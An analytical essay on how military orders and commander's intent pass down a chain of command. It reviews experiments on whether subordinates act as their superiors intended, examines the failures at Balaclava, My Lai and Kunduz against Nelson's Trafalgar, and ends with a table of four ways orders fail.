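Even when a rule reaches a platoon word for word, a soldier may have only a few seconds to apply it when deciding whether to shoot. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, argued that the US forces relied too heavily on a "legislative" model, in which rules of engagement work like laws that are drafted, then interpreted by soldiers and enforced by the authorities. In his view, this model neglects the limits of human thinking under stress. Once shooting starts, soldiers follow principles that repeated or powerful experiences have fixed in their minds, so the rules have to shape those principles mostly beforehand.

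Martins, an Army lawyer, wanted to prevent soldiers from either hesitating under attack or firing too readily. In Beirut in October 1983, marine sentries with contradictory rules hesitated as a truck bomb approached their barracks, and the explosion killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia in 1993, an American soldier, Specialist James Mowris, killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later claimed to have fired a warning shot, as the rules allowed. The court-martial sentenced Mowris for negligent homicide and also criticised his superiors. It found that nobody had stated the rules clearly to the soldiers, and that platoon and squad leaders had used warning shots to stop civilians who were suspect only because they were running.

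He proposed a "training model" in which every soldier would learn a short set of standing rules, abbreviated to RAMP: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure the force used, and protect with deadly force only human life and property that the commander has designated. Units would practise these rules in scenarios covering many kinds of conflict and use a standard format to add rules for a particular operation.

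The two cases support part of this argument, since they show that soldiers can fail badly even when they have written rules. But in both cases the rules, or the way leaders explained them, were also at fault. Someone who favours careful drafting could reasonably reply that training soldiers on contradictory rules would only teach them the contradiction, and that clearer text might have helped the sentries in Beirut.

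Later Army guidance on training has moved much closer to Martins's position. The *Operational Law Handbook* considers realistic scenarios much more effective than classroom teaching, although it gives no figures and admits that the Army has little specific doctrine on how to train soldiers in the rules. Sergeants first talk to soldiers singly or in small groups until each can explain terms such as "hostile intent". The squad then does an exercise with role players. At a practice roadblock, for instance, a group of paramilitaries may approach calmly, grow agitated and finally open fire. In another exercise, a thief tries to steal rations. The soldiers may use force to stop the thief, but deadly force only if the thief threatens them with it. Such exercises also let an instructor watch a soldier face the temptation to break a rule, which may never be visible in real operations.

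Headquarters still use formatted messages and numbered measures, and Martins's own scheme kept a written supplement for each operation. Scenarios seem best suited to judgements that recur, such as whether an approaching driver is hostile. They are less useful for conveying a ban on firing near one pumping station before 1800, which a soldier can learn only from somebody who has the exact words.

Many soldiers carry such details on a pocket card, a short unclassified extract of the rules for their mission. The *Operational Law Handbook* warns that nobody will be able to consult the card in a crisis, and that it cannot replace knowledge of the rules. When the rules change, the unit prints new cards in a different colour and destroys the old ones, or puts a date on every card. It also needs to retrain its soldiers, since those who practised the old rule thoroughly may keep following it.

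## How often do subordinates act as their commander intended?

In an experiment with four US Army battalions, company commanders whose plans no longer fitted the situation did what their battalion commander wanted about half the time by the battalion commanders' judgment, and about a third of the time by the researchers' (Shattuck and Woods, 2000, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*). Army commanders write down their intent and explain it before the operation, which ought to make it easier to follow than in most other complex systems, such as nuclear power plants, where supervisors leave their intent implied in written procedures.

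### Four battalions and 32 decisions

Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. The researchers gave each battalion commander a brigade order, based on a real exercise scenario, to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week on their own orders and briefed them back. The battalion commanders knew the study's purpose, but the company commanders thought they were just practising writing orders.

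An investigator then read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something blocked the company's task, much as the minefield did on Hill 214, but the battalion commander's larger objective was still achievable. In the second, the company had finished its task more easily than expected, and its commander had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the statement of intent contained enough to guide the decision in both cases.

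The battalion commanders first explained how they expected each company commander to respond to the reports. The company commanders then read the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commanders watched the recordings and decided whether each response matched their intent. Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

| Outcome | Episodes |
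|---|---|
| The battalion commander and the researchers both saw a match | 11 |
| The decision matched, but only by coincidence | 3 |
| The decision differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it | 3 |
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches (53 percent), but the researchers counted only 11 (34 percent). The researchers rejected three matches as coincidental because the company commanders had stayed where they were, as the battalion commander wished, only through misreading their information. They rejected another three because the battalion commander had accepted a different decision on the grounds that the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

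The first of these corrections is easy to defend if the question is whether the intent guided the decision, since an officer who stays put because of a misreading may well move next time. The second is more doubtful, because a battalion commander who hears a different plan and finds it acceptable is presumably the best judge of what he or she intended.

### What the successful company commanders did

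Company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and acknowledged that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Those who didn't match it generally didn't mention the intent.

Company commanders also made mistakes that had little to do with how well the battalion commander had expressed the intent. One decided to reposition the company when there was no time, and the enemy would have struck its flank on the move. A few would not act without more information. Others failed to use reports they had on enemy units, or stuck to their assigned task although a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield was endangering the battalion's larger objective. In some cases the two commanders understood a doctrinal term differently.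 If they have different definitions of "delay", for example, the company may do the wrong thing while following the order.

Woods and other colleagues had earlier found two similar kinds of error in nuclear power plants. Operators either kept following a procedure after the situation had changed or departed from it without knowing enough to succeed. Telling subordinates to show more initiative might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

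The experiment can't show whether rereading the intent statement would have helped the unsuccessful officers, because the officers who mentioned it may also have been the more capable tacticians.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service together produced more matches. This counts somewhat against the view that shared experience builds implicit intent, the part a commander leaves unsaid. But sixteen officers under four commanders are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and months in the same battalion are a poor measure of how often two officers have discussed how they make decisions.

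The backbriefs did not prevent the mismatches either. All sixteen company commanders had explained their plans to the battalion commander, but the situation reports described circumstances in which those plans no longer worked. Shattuck and Woods suggest that superiors check subordinates' understanding by asking about hypothetical situations.

### One right answer or several?

In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), the Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart questioned what the 34 percent measures. He pointed out that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched their own course of action, rather than whether it fell within their intent, which might have allowed several responses. In terms of Jim Dubik's diagram, the study measured how close each response came to the point in the middle of the smaller box, while mission command only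 requires the response to be inside the box.

Shattuck and Woods's theory partly supports this objection. They argue that an intent statement should define a space of acceptable solutions, and they criticise statements that prescribe a path, because a path is useless once something unforeseen blocks it. But they also want subordinates to respond as the superior would if present, and their scoring uses that standard.

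If the three responses that the battalion commanders accepted as "along the right lines" count as successes, the total rises from 11 to 14 of 32, or 44 percent. If the reasons for a decision don't matter, it returns to 17. Nobody appears to have asked the battalion commanders whether any of the other 15 responses would have been acceptable, so the share that stayed within the intent could be higher. It was hardly close to 100 percent, because some of the 15 had obvious faults, such as the move that the company had no time to complete. The 34 percent is therefore a fair measure of how often company commanders reached the battalion commander's own solution for sound reasons, but it probably understates how often they served the battalion commander's purpose.

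The sample adds much uncertainty to either reading. If the 32 episodes had been independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate between about 20 and 52 percent. But every company commander answered twice and every battalion commander judged eight responses, so the episodes were not independent and the real range is wider.

The figures also apply only to moments when a plan has stopped fitting the situation, because the researchers wrote the situation reports to create such moments. When the plan still fits, a company that follows its order may do what the commander wants without anyone having understood the intent. It is also unclear whether officers would do better or worse in the field, where they would be tired and in danger but might be able to see the ground for themselves or reach the battalion by radio.

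The stricter test has some merit. A response can lie within the commander's intent and still surprise neighbouring companies, which may be counting on a different one. Moshe Dayan, who led the Israeli forces in the Sinai campaign of 1956, gave his brigade commanders much independence and later regretted it because they failed to coordinate their movements. At one point, one brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Where units depend closely on one another, a superior may reasonably want subordinates to be predictable.

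In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection, Stewart describes a later proposal by Geoffrey Hone and colleagues that would directly test what he had in mind. A senior commander reads the orders that subordinates one or two levels down have written, then judges only whether those orders use the available forces to best serve the intent. Many different plans could pass. Hone and colleagues had not yet tried the method.

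### What commanders write and what officers value

Stewart suspected that the scoring of Shattuck's experiment reflected an American habit. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who study command and control, had distinguished two ways of giving subordinates objectives. A "problem-solving" order gives substantial guidance on how to reach them. A "problem-bounding" order states them in general terms and leaves the solution open, often with only a third as much detail. Alberts and Hayes classed the US Army as problem-solving and the British as problem-bounding. Stewart looked for evidence of this difference in studies of intent statements from three countries.

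The American study, by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, examined 35 statements that commanders had written during brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center in California. With the help of seven officers, each with more than 20 years of service, Klein identified seven components:

- the purpose of the mission, meaning the higher-level goals it serves
- the mission objective, with an image of the desired outcome
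- the sequence of the plan
- the rationale for the plan
- key decisions
- anti-goals, meaning outcomes the commander does not want
- constraints and considerations, where "constraints" seems to have its everyday sense of any limit.

Klein divided each statement into short blocks and assigned each block to one of the components. The objective or desired outcome appeared in 34 of the 35 statements. Only eight contained any higher-level goals, and only five contained an anti-goal. More than a third of the text was about the plan, and Klein saw little reason for this because the plan appears elsewhere in the order.

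Shattuck recorded an example of the problem at the same training centre. A brigade commander who took pride in his intent statements wrote a long one that consisted mostly of instructions for each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the unit's mission, the brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, pointed to one task and explained that unless the battalion got it right, another task force could not get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably the clearer statement of intent. It gave the battalion commander a reason for the task, which most of the written statement did not.

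The design of the exercises may explain the lack of higher-level goals. Klein noted that no division or corps was operating in them, so the brigade commanders had little higher purpose to pass on. Stewart suggested another reason, that commanders who leave subordinates little freedom see little need to explain the context.

Two surveys asked officers what an intent statement should contain. In Australia, P. J. Murphy had 76 army officers, from captain to colonel, rate Klein's components on a six-point scale, with the objective and the desired outcome as separate items. In Britain, J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 service members, nearly all from the army, to name the components themselves and say how important each was. Stewart compared the results with Klein's, treating the components that appeared most often in Klein's statements as the most important. In the table, 1 is the highest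 rank.

| Component | US statements (Klein) | Australian survey (Murphy) | British survey (Molloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Desired outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose of the mission | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Sequence of the plan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | No equivalent |
| Constraints and considerations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | No equivalent |
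| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | No equivalent |

The largest difference is in purpose, which ranks third or fourth in the surveys but seventh in the American statements. This may reflect a national difference, which would fit the idea of a problem-solving US Army, or a difference in method. Klein counted what commanders wrote, while Murphy and Molloy asked officers what they considered important, and an officer can rate purpose highly in a questionnaire but still leave it out of an order. The table cannot separate the two explanations because it includes no Australian or British orders and no American survey.

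The results for anti-goals are more consistent. American commanders seldom wrote them down, Australian officers rated them lowest even when shown the item, and the British respondents did not come up with the category. Officers may expect to find prohibitions in the coordinating instructions or the rules of engagement. But an anti-goal is broader than a restraint. "Do not let the town's water supply fail" describes an outcome to avoid, and a subordinate could use it to judge many actions that no rule mentions.

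In *United in Fact?*, a monograph for the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, the British major Firth compared how American and British officers apply their doctrine. According to Stewart, Firth asked 30 officers from each army whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Of the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent, and the rest divided about equally between task and purpose. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, even with 30 officers on each side. Its meaning is less certain, because American officers who are used to finding the plan inside the intent statement may have understood "intent" differently.

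### Testing whole headquarters

Later researchers tried to measure whether a commander and a larger group shared the same intent. Murphy gave an Australian brigade commander and the subordinate commanders short descriptions of events and asked them to rank four possible reactions. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their superior. The group was too small for formal analysis, but the case illustrates how subordinates' plans may fit together well in a rehearsal without matching what the commander wants.

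*Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) reports a much larger test from Multinational Experiment 3, a two-week planning experiment that the United States, five partner countries and NATO ran in February 2004. The main coalition headquarters had about 64 staff, who worked from their own countries over a network. On four days, they judged a total of 24 statements about the commander's intent as true or false. The researchers had prepared the statements with the commander. The staff got 70 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If they answered correctly whenever they knew and guessed otherwise, they knew the answer to about 40 percent of the statements.

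Even so, the staff were fairly confident, with an average rating of 5 out of 7. The command group, which worked most closely with the commander, often considered the other groups' actions highly consistent with the intent, while the operations staff often rated their colleagues at 50 percent or lower.

Farrell concluded that common intent was between low and medium, but he acknowledged that the thresholds in part of his analysis were arbitrary. Stewart notes that nobody has a validated measure of common intent. The headquarters also failed to produce the order expected from its planning. This is weak evidence about intent because the staff had too little training in an unfamiliar planning method and changed the procedure as they went.

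Andrew Leggatt's analysis of the same experiment, which Stewart summarises in Stouffer and Farley's collection, found that staff groups close to the commander in the organisation scored better than more distant ones. The difference came from the false statements. All the groups were about equally good at recognising what the commander wanted, but the more distant ones were worse at recognising what he did not want. Stewart's explanation is that commanders use their orders mainly to describe what they want, so everyone else has to infer the rest from what they know of the commander. This is plausible and fits the scarcity of anti-goals in Klein's statements, but it remains a hypothesis because some of the false statements may have described low priorities or irrelevant outcomes, not things the commander wanted to prevent.

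Leggatt also found that staff in the non-English-speaking countries scored lower than the others but were just as confident, so the problem could not be detected from their confidence. They may have misunderstood the intent, the test statements or both.

Better communications equipment does not necessarily help. *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce et al., 2007) describes an experiment in Singapore in October 2006, in which two groups made up mostly of Singaporean soldiers ran a simulated peace enforcement operation. The first group had text chat, email, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings. The second also had video conferencing, shared maps and whiteboards, and tools for editing documents together. The researchers expected the second group to understand the situation and the commander's intent better, and tested both groups' understanding with true-or-false statements.

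They measured performance with a statistic called d′, which allows for the fact that some people are readier than others to answer "true":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true statements a person accepts, F is the share of false statements they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who cannot tell true from false has a d′ of zero. The first group averaged 1.35 and the second 0.49. For someone who leans towards neither answer, these values correspond to about 75 and 60 percent correct. The two groups did not differ in confidence.

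The experiment does not show that the extra tools caused the whole gap. Only 21 people in the first group and 23 in the second completed all the tests. About two thirds of the first group had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 18 percent of those in the second group who answered the question. The researchers also wrote new statements during each run, so the tests may not have been equally hard for the two groups. Finally, the first group's commander gave one staff member, the "crisis manager", sole responsibility for making sure that everyone understood the intent, through meetings and emails to the brigade commanders, and the experiment cannot show how much that person contributed.

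### Training officers to read each other's intent

Shattuck proposed turning his experiment into a training exercise. After the usual orders and backbriefs, the unit's second-in-command writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded unexpectedly. The commander and the subordinates respond to them separately on video, then watch the recordings together and discuss where their reasoning differed. All four battalion commanders in the study considered the exercise worthwhile. Molloy and colleagues later built a computer program for similar training, in which officers write orders, receive new information and revise them. The program cannot automatically compare their answers with a correct solution, so the feedback depends on the trainer.

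*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a simpler method with 166 US soldiers in 49 teams. A leader describes a situation, asks "what if" questions and discusses with the team why each answer does or does not fit the leader's intent. The only equipment is a folding pocket card. The teams talked through one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. In one sample scenario, a soldier returns from leave and asks the leader for advice because he saw a comrade's wife flirting with other men while he was away.

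Subordinates' answers to a questionnaire agreed with their leader's significantly more often after the discussion than before, and 70 percent of the participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. Without a comparison group, though, the researchers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the method rather than from an hour's conversation or from answering similar questions twice. They had also assembled some of the teams at random for the session, under a randomly chosen leader, so the gain may differ in units that already work together. They measured agreement immediately after the discussion, and no team then had to act on the leader's intent in a situation it had not discussed.

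## How have orders and prohibitions changed on the way down in real operations?

Experiments on commander's intent compare one superior's wishes with one subordinate's decision. Inquiries into real operations can trace a single order through everyone who handled it, and they sometimes show where a prohibition was lost. But witnesses often had a career or their freedom to protect, and governments seldom investigate orders that worked. The disasters at Balaclava, My Lai and Kunduz can therefore show how orders go wrong but not how often. Nelson's victory at Trafalgar serves as a comparison.

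### Balaclava, 1854

In October 1854, during the Crimean War, British, French and Turkish troops were besieging the Russian port of Sevastopol, and the British brought in supplies through the harbour of Balaclava. At dawn on 25 October, a Russian force attacked the harbour's outer defences and captured several small forts on a line of low heights, along with nine British guns. Lord Raglan, the British commander, watched from much higher ground to the rear. The Earl of Lucan commanded his cavalry in the valley, with the Heavy Brigade under General Scarlett and the Light Brigade under the Earl of Cardigan.

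Lucan received four orders that day and read them out in the House of Lords the following March, after the army had recalled him and refused him a court martial. Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava* records the speech, in which he defended his own conduct but gave the wording of the orders that mattered.

The third order was for the cavalry to advance and take any chance to recover the heights, with infantry in support. Lucan moved forward and waited. After thirty to forty minutes some of the infantry still had not come, and most of those who had were sitting or lying down with their weapons stacked. The text of the order also changed later. Lucan's original had a full stop before "Advance on two fronts", so the cavalry had to advance. A copy in one of Raglan's letters ran the two sentences together, which made the instruction apply to the infantry. Lucan conceded that the mistake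 might have been in the copy he had supplied.

Raglan, meanwhile, had concluded that the Russians were about to tow away the captured guns. History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade* describes him as anxious to match his mentor, the Duke of Wellington, who had never lost a gun. Raglan's senior staff officer, General Richard Airey, wrote out a fourth order. It told the cavalry to move rapidly to the front, "follow the enemy" and try to stop them "carrying away the guns". It added that horse artillery could go too, that French cavalry was on the left, and that the matter was "immediate". Airey later told Lucan that he had first given the instructions orally to Captain Louis Nolan, the aide who would carry them, and had written them down only when Nolan was already turning his horse.

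The order did not specify whose guns it meant or where they were. Raglan hardly needed to think about that, because he could see them.

| Officer | What he could see | What he took "the guns" to be |
|---|---|---|
| Raglan | The heights, the captured forts and the valley | The British guns lost that morning |
| Nolan | Raglan's view, until he rode down | Uncertain |
| Lucan | By his own account, neither enemy nor guns | The Russian guns at the far end of the valley |
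| Cardigan | The valley in front of his brigade | The same Russian guns |

Lucan asked Nolan where and what he should attack. According to Lucan, Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and answered disrespectfully, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns!" Lucan claimed that no guns were in sight. This is hard to reconcile with the National Army Museum in London's account, which says the cavalry commanders could see only the guns of a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley. On either account, Lucan could not see the guns Raglan meant. Raglan had wanted the cavalry to go to the Causeway Heights, as the historian Hibbert notes, and events there were invisible from the valley.

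Cardigan objected when Lucan passed the order on. Lucan entirely agreed with him but replied that the order came from Raglan. The Light Brigade then charged the battery, with Russian artillery on its flanks as well as in front. Brewminate, a history website, puts the losses at 110 killed, 130 wounded and 58 captured, about 40 percent of the brigade.

The argument over blame began that evening. Raglan told Lucan that a lieutenant general who disapproved of the charge should have used his discretion and not made it. In his official despatch, printed in The Gazette, Raglan blamed "some misconception of the instruction to advance", which had led Lucan to think he had to attack at all hazards. Lucan replied that the Queen's Regulations required officers to obey an order brought by an aide as readily as one from the general in person. He also took the line about the French cavalry to mean a joint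 attack, in which the French would suffer alone if he held back.

In Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Lucan*, a member of the House of Commons named Berkeley maintained that nothing could be clearer than the fourth order. He stressed the word "follow", which he thought could only mean going after a broken force in retreat. The wording supports him, because an enemy does not carry away a battery that is standing ready to fire, and Lucan knew that the Russians had captured British guns. Lucan could have worked out the right target by reading the fourth order together with the third, which was about recovering the heights. But he insisted that neither Raglan nor Airey had ever told him the two were connected.

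Historians still disagree about Nolan, who died early in the charge and never gave his side. According to History Revealed, no officer despised the cavalry commanders more, which made him a poor choice of messenger. International Business Times' *Errant junior officer to blame for disastrous Charge of the Light Brigade* cites a letter by another officer, Lieutenant Frederick Maxse, as evidence that Nolan exaggerated the order by telling Lucan to attack immediately. The written order contained the word "immediate" but not "attack". According to Weapons and Warfare, a less reliable website, Raglan called out a further instruction as Nolan rode off. If Raglan shouted that the cavalry must attack at once, as some accounts have it, Nolan delivered the message faithfully and the spoken order differed from the written one.

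Two commanders in succession thought the order senseless, and neither sent a query back to Raglan. Lucan said that he had no opportunity to ask, although by his own estimate Raglan was only a quarter of a mile behind him, up a steep slope. Riding up the hill and back would have taken some minutes. A backbrief would have taken some minutes too, but the words "I shall charge the battery at the end of the valley" would surely have brought a correction.

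Lucan also claimed that Raglan was wrong to think the Russians were removing the guns, though this claim gets less attention. If he was right, the order was based on a factual mistake as well as badly worded. The orders at My Lai were also based on a factual mistake, with far more disastrous results.

### My Lai, 1968

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers massacred Vietnamese civilians in two hamlets of Son My village, one of which the army called My Lai (4). The army hid the killings for over a year, then appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to investigate. His inquiry could not establish the exact death toll, but put it at no fewer than 175 and possibly more than 400. Famous Trials, an online archive of trial documents, reproduces its finding that the massacre "resulted primarily from the nature of the orders" issued within one task force. The inquiry also found that officers had added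 to the task force commander's order and the accompanying intelligence estimate as they passed them down.

That commander was Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who led about 500 men. He wanted to stop the enemy from using Son My as a supply base and to destroy parts of an enemy battalion he believed was there. C Company, under Captain Ernest Medina, would land by helicopter near My Lai (4). B Company, under Captain Earl Michles, would reinforce C Company or land near another hamlet, and A Company would block the way out to the north.

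Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* describes Barker's order and the change of tone in Medina's briefing. The inquiry's separate findings on Medina, also in the Famous Trials collection, add what he told his men about civilians.

| Level | What people heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Barker to his company commanders | Burn the houses, kill the livestock, destroy the food and perhaps close the wells | Nothing about protecting civilians they might find |
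| Medina to C Company | Nearly all civilians would have gone to market by 0700, and anyone still there would be Viet Cong or a sympathiser | A motive of revenge, and a rule that turned every remaining villager into an enemy |
| C Company's soldiers | Many expected to meet only armed enemies, whom they were to destroy | A forecast about the enemy became an order about everyone in the village |

The statement about the market was false, and many villagers were at home when the helicopters landed. Soldiers who expect a fortified enemy camp and find women cooking breakfast ordinarily have good reason to conclude that the estimate was wrong. But Medina had added that anyone who remained was an enemy or a sympathiser, so a family in its house seemed to confirm the briefing. A false premise of this kind is much more dangerous than a plain error about numbers or places, because soldiers can mistake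 the evidence against it for support.

Barker's silence about civilians mattered for a similar reason. American law and army regulations already forbade killing them, but some soldiers had heard the rules in a single hour of basic training, and some of their instructors then told stories about shooting civilians. A commander can leave the law of war to implicit intent only if his soldiers expect to follow it. The order to burn houses and spoil wells suggested to Barker's soldiers that they were not expected to, since it treated villages as places nobody needed to live in. The inquiry held that Medina, by planning and supervising this unlawful destruction of inhabited hamlets, "impliedly directed the killing of any persons found there".

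Whether he also ordered it outright is disputed. The Nation quotes a squad leader who recalled that Medina "had orders to kill everybody that was in that village". Medina denied ordering the killing of civilians, and a court martial acquitted him in 1971. Both Medina and the soldiers who took part had an obvious motive for their accounts, since an explicit order would have incriminated him and helped to excuse them. Barker and Michles could not settle the matter because both died in a helicopter accident three months after the massacre.

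Another dispute is about where the fault began. According to a report carried by Common Dreams (2008), a directive from the headquarters of General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, did not extend its policy of humane treatment to civilians in areas long under Communist rule, such as My Lai. The report concludes that Westmoreland was therefore responsible. The Nation likewise argues that the inquiry shielded him.

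According to testimony, Medina and Michles gave their subordinates much the same message in separate briefings, and soldiers of both companies committed murder that day. Two captains are unlikely to have invented the message independently, which points above company level, to Barker's briefing or to attitudes common to the whole brigade. Peers found that officers had let a permissive attitude towards civilian life develop before My Lai. None of this shows that Westmoreland's directive was the source. The story about the market and the talk of revenge were local additions, and a policy of withholding protection from some civilians is very different from an order to kill them.

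The most effective check came from someone outside the chain of command that had passed down the false premise. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation, saw from the air that the dead and wounded were civilians. He landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown out. He also reported the killings, but his superiors took no effective action.

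Like the orders, the reports sent up the chain of command were unreliable. When the task force asked that afternoon how many women and children might have died, Michles reported none. The inquiry, in a chapter Famous Trials also reproduces, could not tell whether he was lying or passing on a lieutenant's lie. In April the brigade commander reported that crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians. Nothing more happened until March 1969, when Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to the Secretary of Defense and others.

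### Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* concludes that neither the crew nor the troops on the ground knew it was a hospital. They meant to hit a building that insurgents controlled, about 400 metres away.

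The request passed through several people. An Afghan unit was working with a US Special Forces team, whose commander relied on a controller, a soldier trained to direct aircraft, to talk to the gunship. The crew received the correct coordinates of the intended building and a description of it. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said at a press conference that November that the crew had moved several miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at the aircraft. He said the targeting system was less accurate at that distance, and the coordinates led it to an open field, which didn't match the description.

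An empty field was clearly not the target, so the crew looked for a nearby building that fitted the description. They found a large one, which was the hospital. When the aircraft later came closer, its system pointed to the right building. But the description fitted both buildings, and after an exchange with the ground commander and the controller, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital.

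The order at Kunduz, unlike the one at Balaclava, included precise coordinates. The crew lost confidence in them after the system led them to a field, and kept trusting the looser description even once the coordinates were right again. When two ways of identifying a target disagree, the safe response is to hold fire until somebody finds out why. The people on the ground could do little to help because they could not see what the crew saw, and each side could say "large building" and believe that the other meant the same one.

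The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack. MSF had given the correct coordinates to several US officials, and the military had entered them properly, but the aircraft's crew did not have ready access to the list. According to Campbell, the aircraft had taken off early to answer an urgent call, without the usual briefing or the no-strike information, and an equipment failure in flight then stopped it from exchanging electronic messages and video with its headquarters.

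Even with access to the list, the crew might not have learned that they were aiming at a hospital. The coordinates they had received were for an unprotected building, so they would have found a match only by looking up the building they were actually aiming at. By Campbell's account, the crew sent that building's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

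The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and from about 2:19 MSF staff were telling US officials that their hospital was under fire. It was not clear at first who was shooting, and the warning had to pass through several echelons. The Special Forces commander halted the strike at about 2:38, so the correct information took about nineteen minutes to get from US officials to the person who could act on it. Central Command judged that several of its people took inadequate steps in that period.

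Doctors Without Borders (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its own staff, while the US investigation found at least 30. The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might call for discipline. Their commanders imposed reprimands, removals from post and retraining. Campbell concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He did not conclude that they had committed a war crime, a term that Central Command considers typically reserved for intentional acts.

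MSF did not accept the military's investigation as sufficient and called for an independent one. The investigation found no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily have seen at night, while MSF maintained that the hospital was brightly lit, with MSF flags on its roof. Both may be true, because an MSF flag is not a red cross or red crescent. Investigators had access to more than 65 witnesses and to classified records, so their account of the sequence is probably the best available, but the US military was investigating itself and much of the evidence remains secret.

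### Trafalgar, 1805

Nelson expected his signals to fail. His secret memorandum of 9 October 1805, written twelve days before Trafalgar, began with the difficulty of forming forty ships into a line of battle in variable winds and thick weather. He therefore decided that the fleet would fight in the order in which it sailed, which removed the manoeuvre that needed the most signalling. His second-in-command, Cuthbert Collingwood, would direct his own line. The fleet was to break into the enemy's line and overpower its centre and rear before the ships at the front could turn back to help. Nelson wanted the attackers to be a quarter stronger than the part they cut off.

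Nelson took care that his plan reached his officers. According to the editor's notes in *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, the admirals and captains received signed copies. With Collingwood's copy he sent a letter, quoted by The 1805 Club, explaining that he wanted "to place you perfectly at ease respecting my intentions". He also had the captains to dinner in the days after he joined the fleet. George Duff of the *Mars* told his wife, in a letter printed in *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, that Nelson was the pleasantest admiral he had ever served under. The battle was then three weeks away, so the two men had little time to build the understanding that armies usually credit to long service together.

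The battle differed from the plan in some respects. Nelson had 27 ships instead of the forty it assumed, against 33 enemy ships, and he never formed the separate squadron of fast ships that the memorandum describes. He attacked in two columns that sailed almost straight at the enemy, and naval historians argued for over a century about whether this followed the memorandum or abandoned it. Captain George Hope of the *Defence*, however, wrote on his copy that Nelson had attacked in agreement with the instructions. The aim had not changed, and it probably mattered more to a captain in the battle than the formation did.

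Nelson still used flags and detailed orders. The night before the battle, he told his frigates exactly how to report the enemy's movements in the dark. They were to show two blue lights together every hour if the enemy steered south and fire three quick guns every hour if it steered west (instruction reproduced by the Naval Historical Society of Australia). Such a code leaves nothing to judgement, which suits a message that must mean the same thing to everyone who receives it. The famous "England expects" signal went up shortly before noon, when the *Victory* was about a mile and a half from the enemy's line (Baker, 1995, *The True Story of Nelson's Famous Signal*). It contained no tactical instruction. Collingwood is said to have grumbled that he wished Nelson would stop signalling, since they all knew what to do.

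Alberts, Conley and colleagues (2015), in *C2 by Design*, a handbook on command and control, attribute Nelson's victory partly to his decision to delegate to his captains rather than insist on rigid obedience to flag signals. They contrast him with the German high command in the Battle of the Frontiers in 1914, which relied on a method of command that had worked before. The method assumed that German forces across the front understood events in the same way, and in this battle they did not.

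Nelson's fallback rule was that a captain who could not see or understand the signals should place his ship alongside an enemy's. Following it required very little shared understanding, because almost any enemy ship would do and captains did not have to work out which one Nelson had in mind. A captain could also see his objective, which Lucan could not. Choosing a less useful opponent did little harm, since the captain would still be helping, whereas the building attacked by mistake in Kunduz was a hospital.

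Trafalgar is a limited example because the captains had hardly any restraints to remember, beyond taking care not to hit each other in the smoke. Nelson's rule shows how a purpose can survive without communication, but it never had to convey a prohibition. One battle also can't separate the effect of the memorandum from that of British gunnery and seamanship, which were much better than their opponents'.

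### Four ways in which orders fail

The three disasters contain four distinct faults, which call for different questions.

| Way of failing | What happens | Where | A question that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | Superior and subordinate use the same words for different things | Balaclava | Which guns, and where are they? |
| False premise | The order contains an untrue statement about the situation, and subordinates act on it | My Lai | What would we see if this were wrong, and what would we do then? |
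| Missing restraint | A prohibition exists higher up but does not reach the person who acts | My Lai, Kunduz | What must we not do or hit here? |
| Substituted target | The order identifies the right target, but the subordinate acts against another that resembles it | Kunduz | What is at the exact spot we are aiming at now? |

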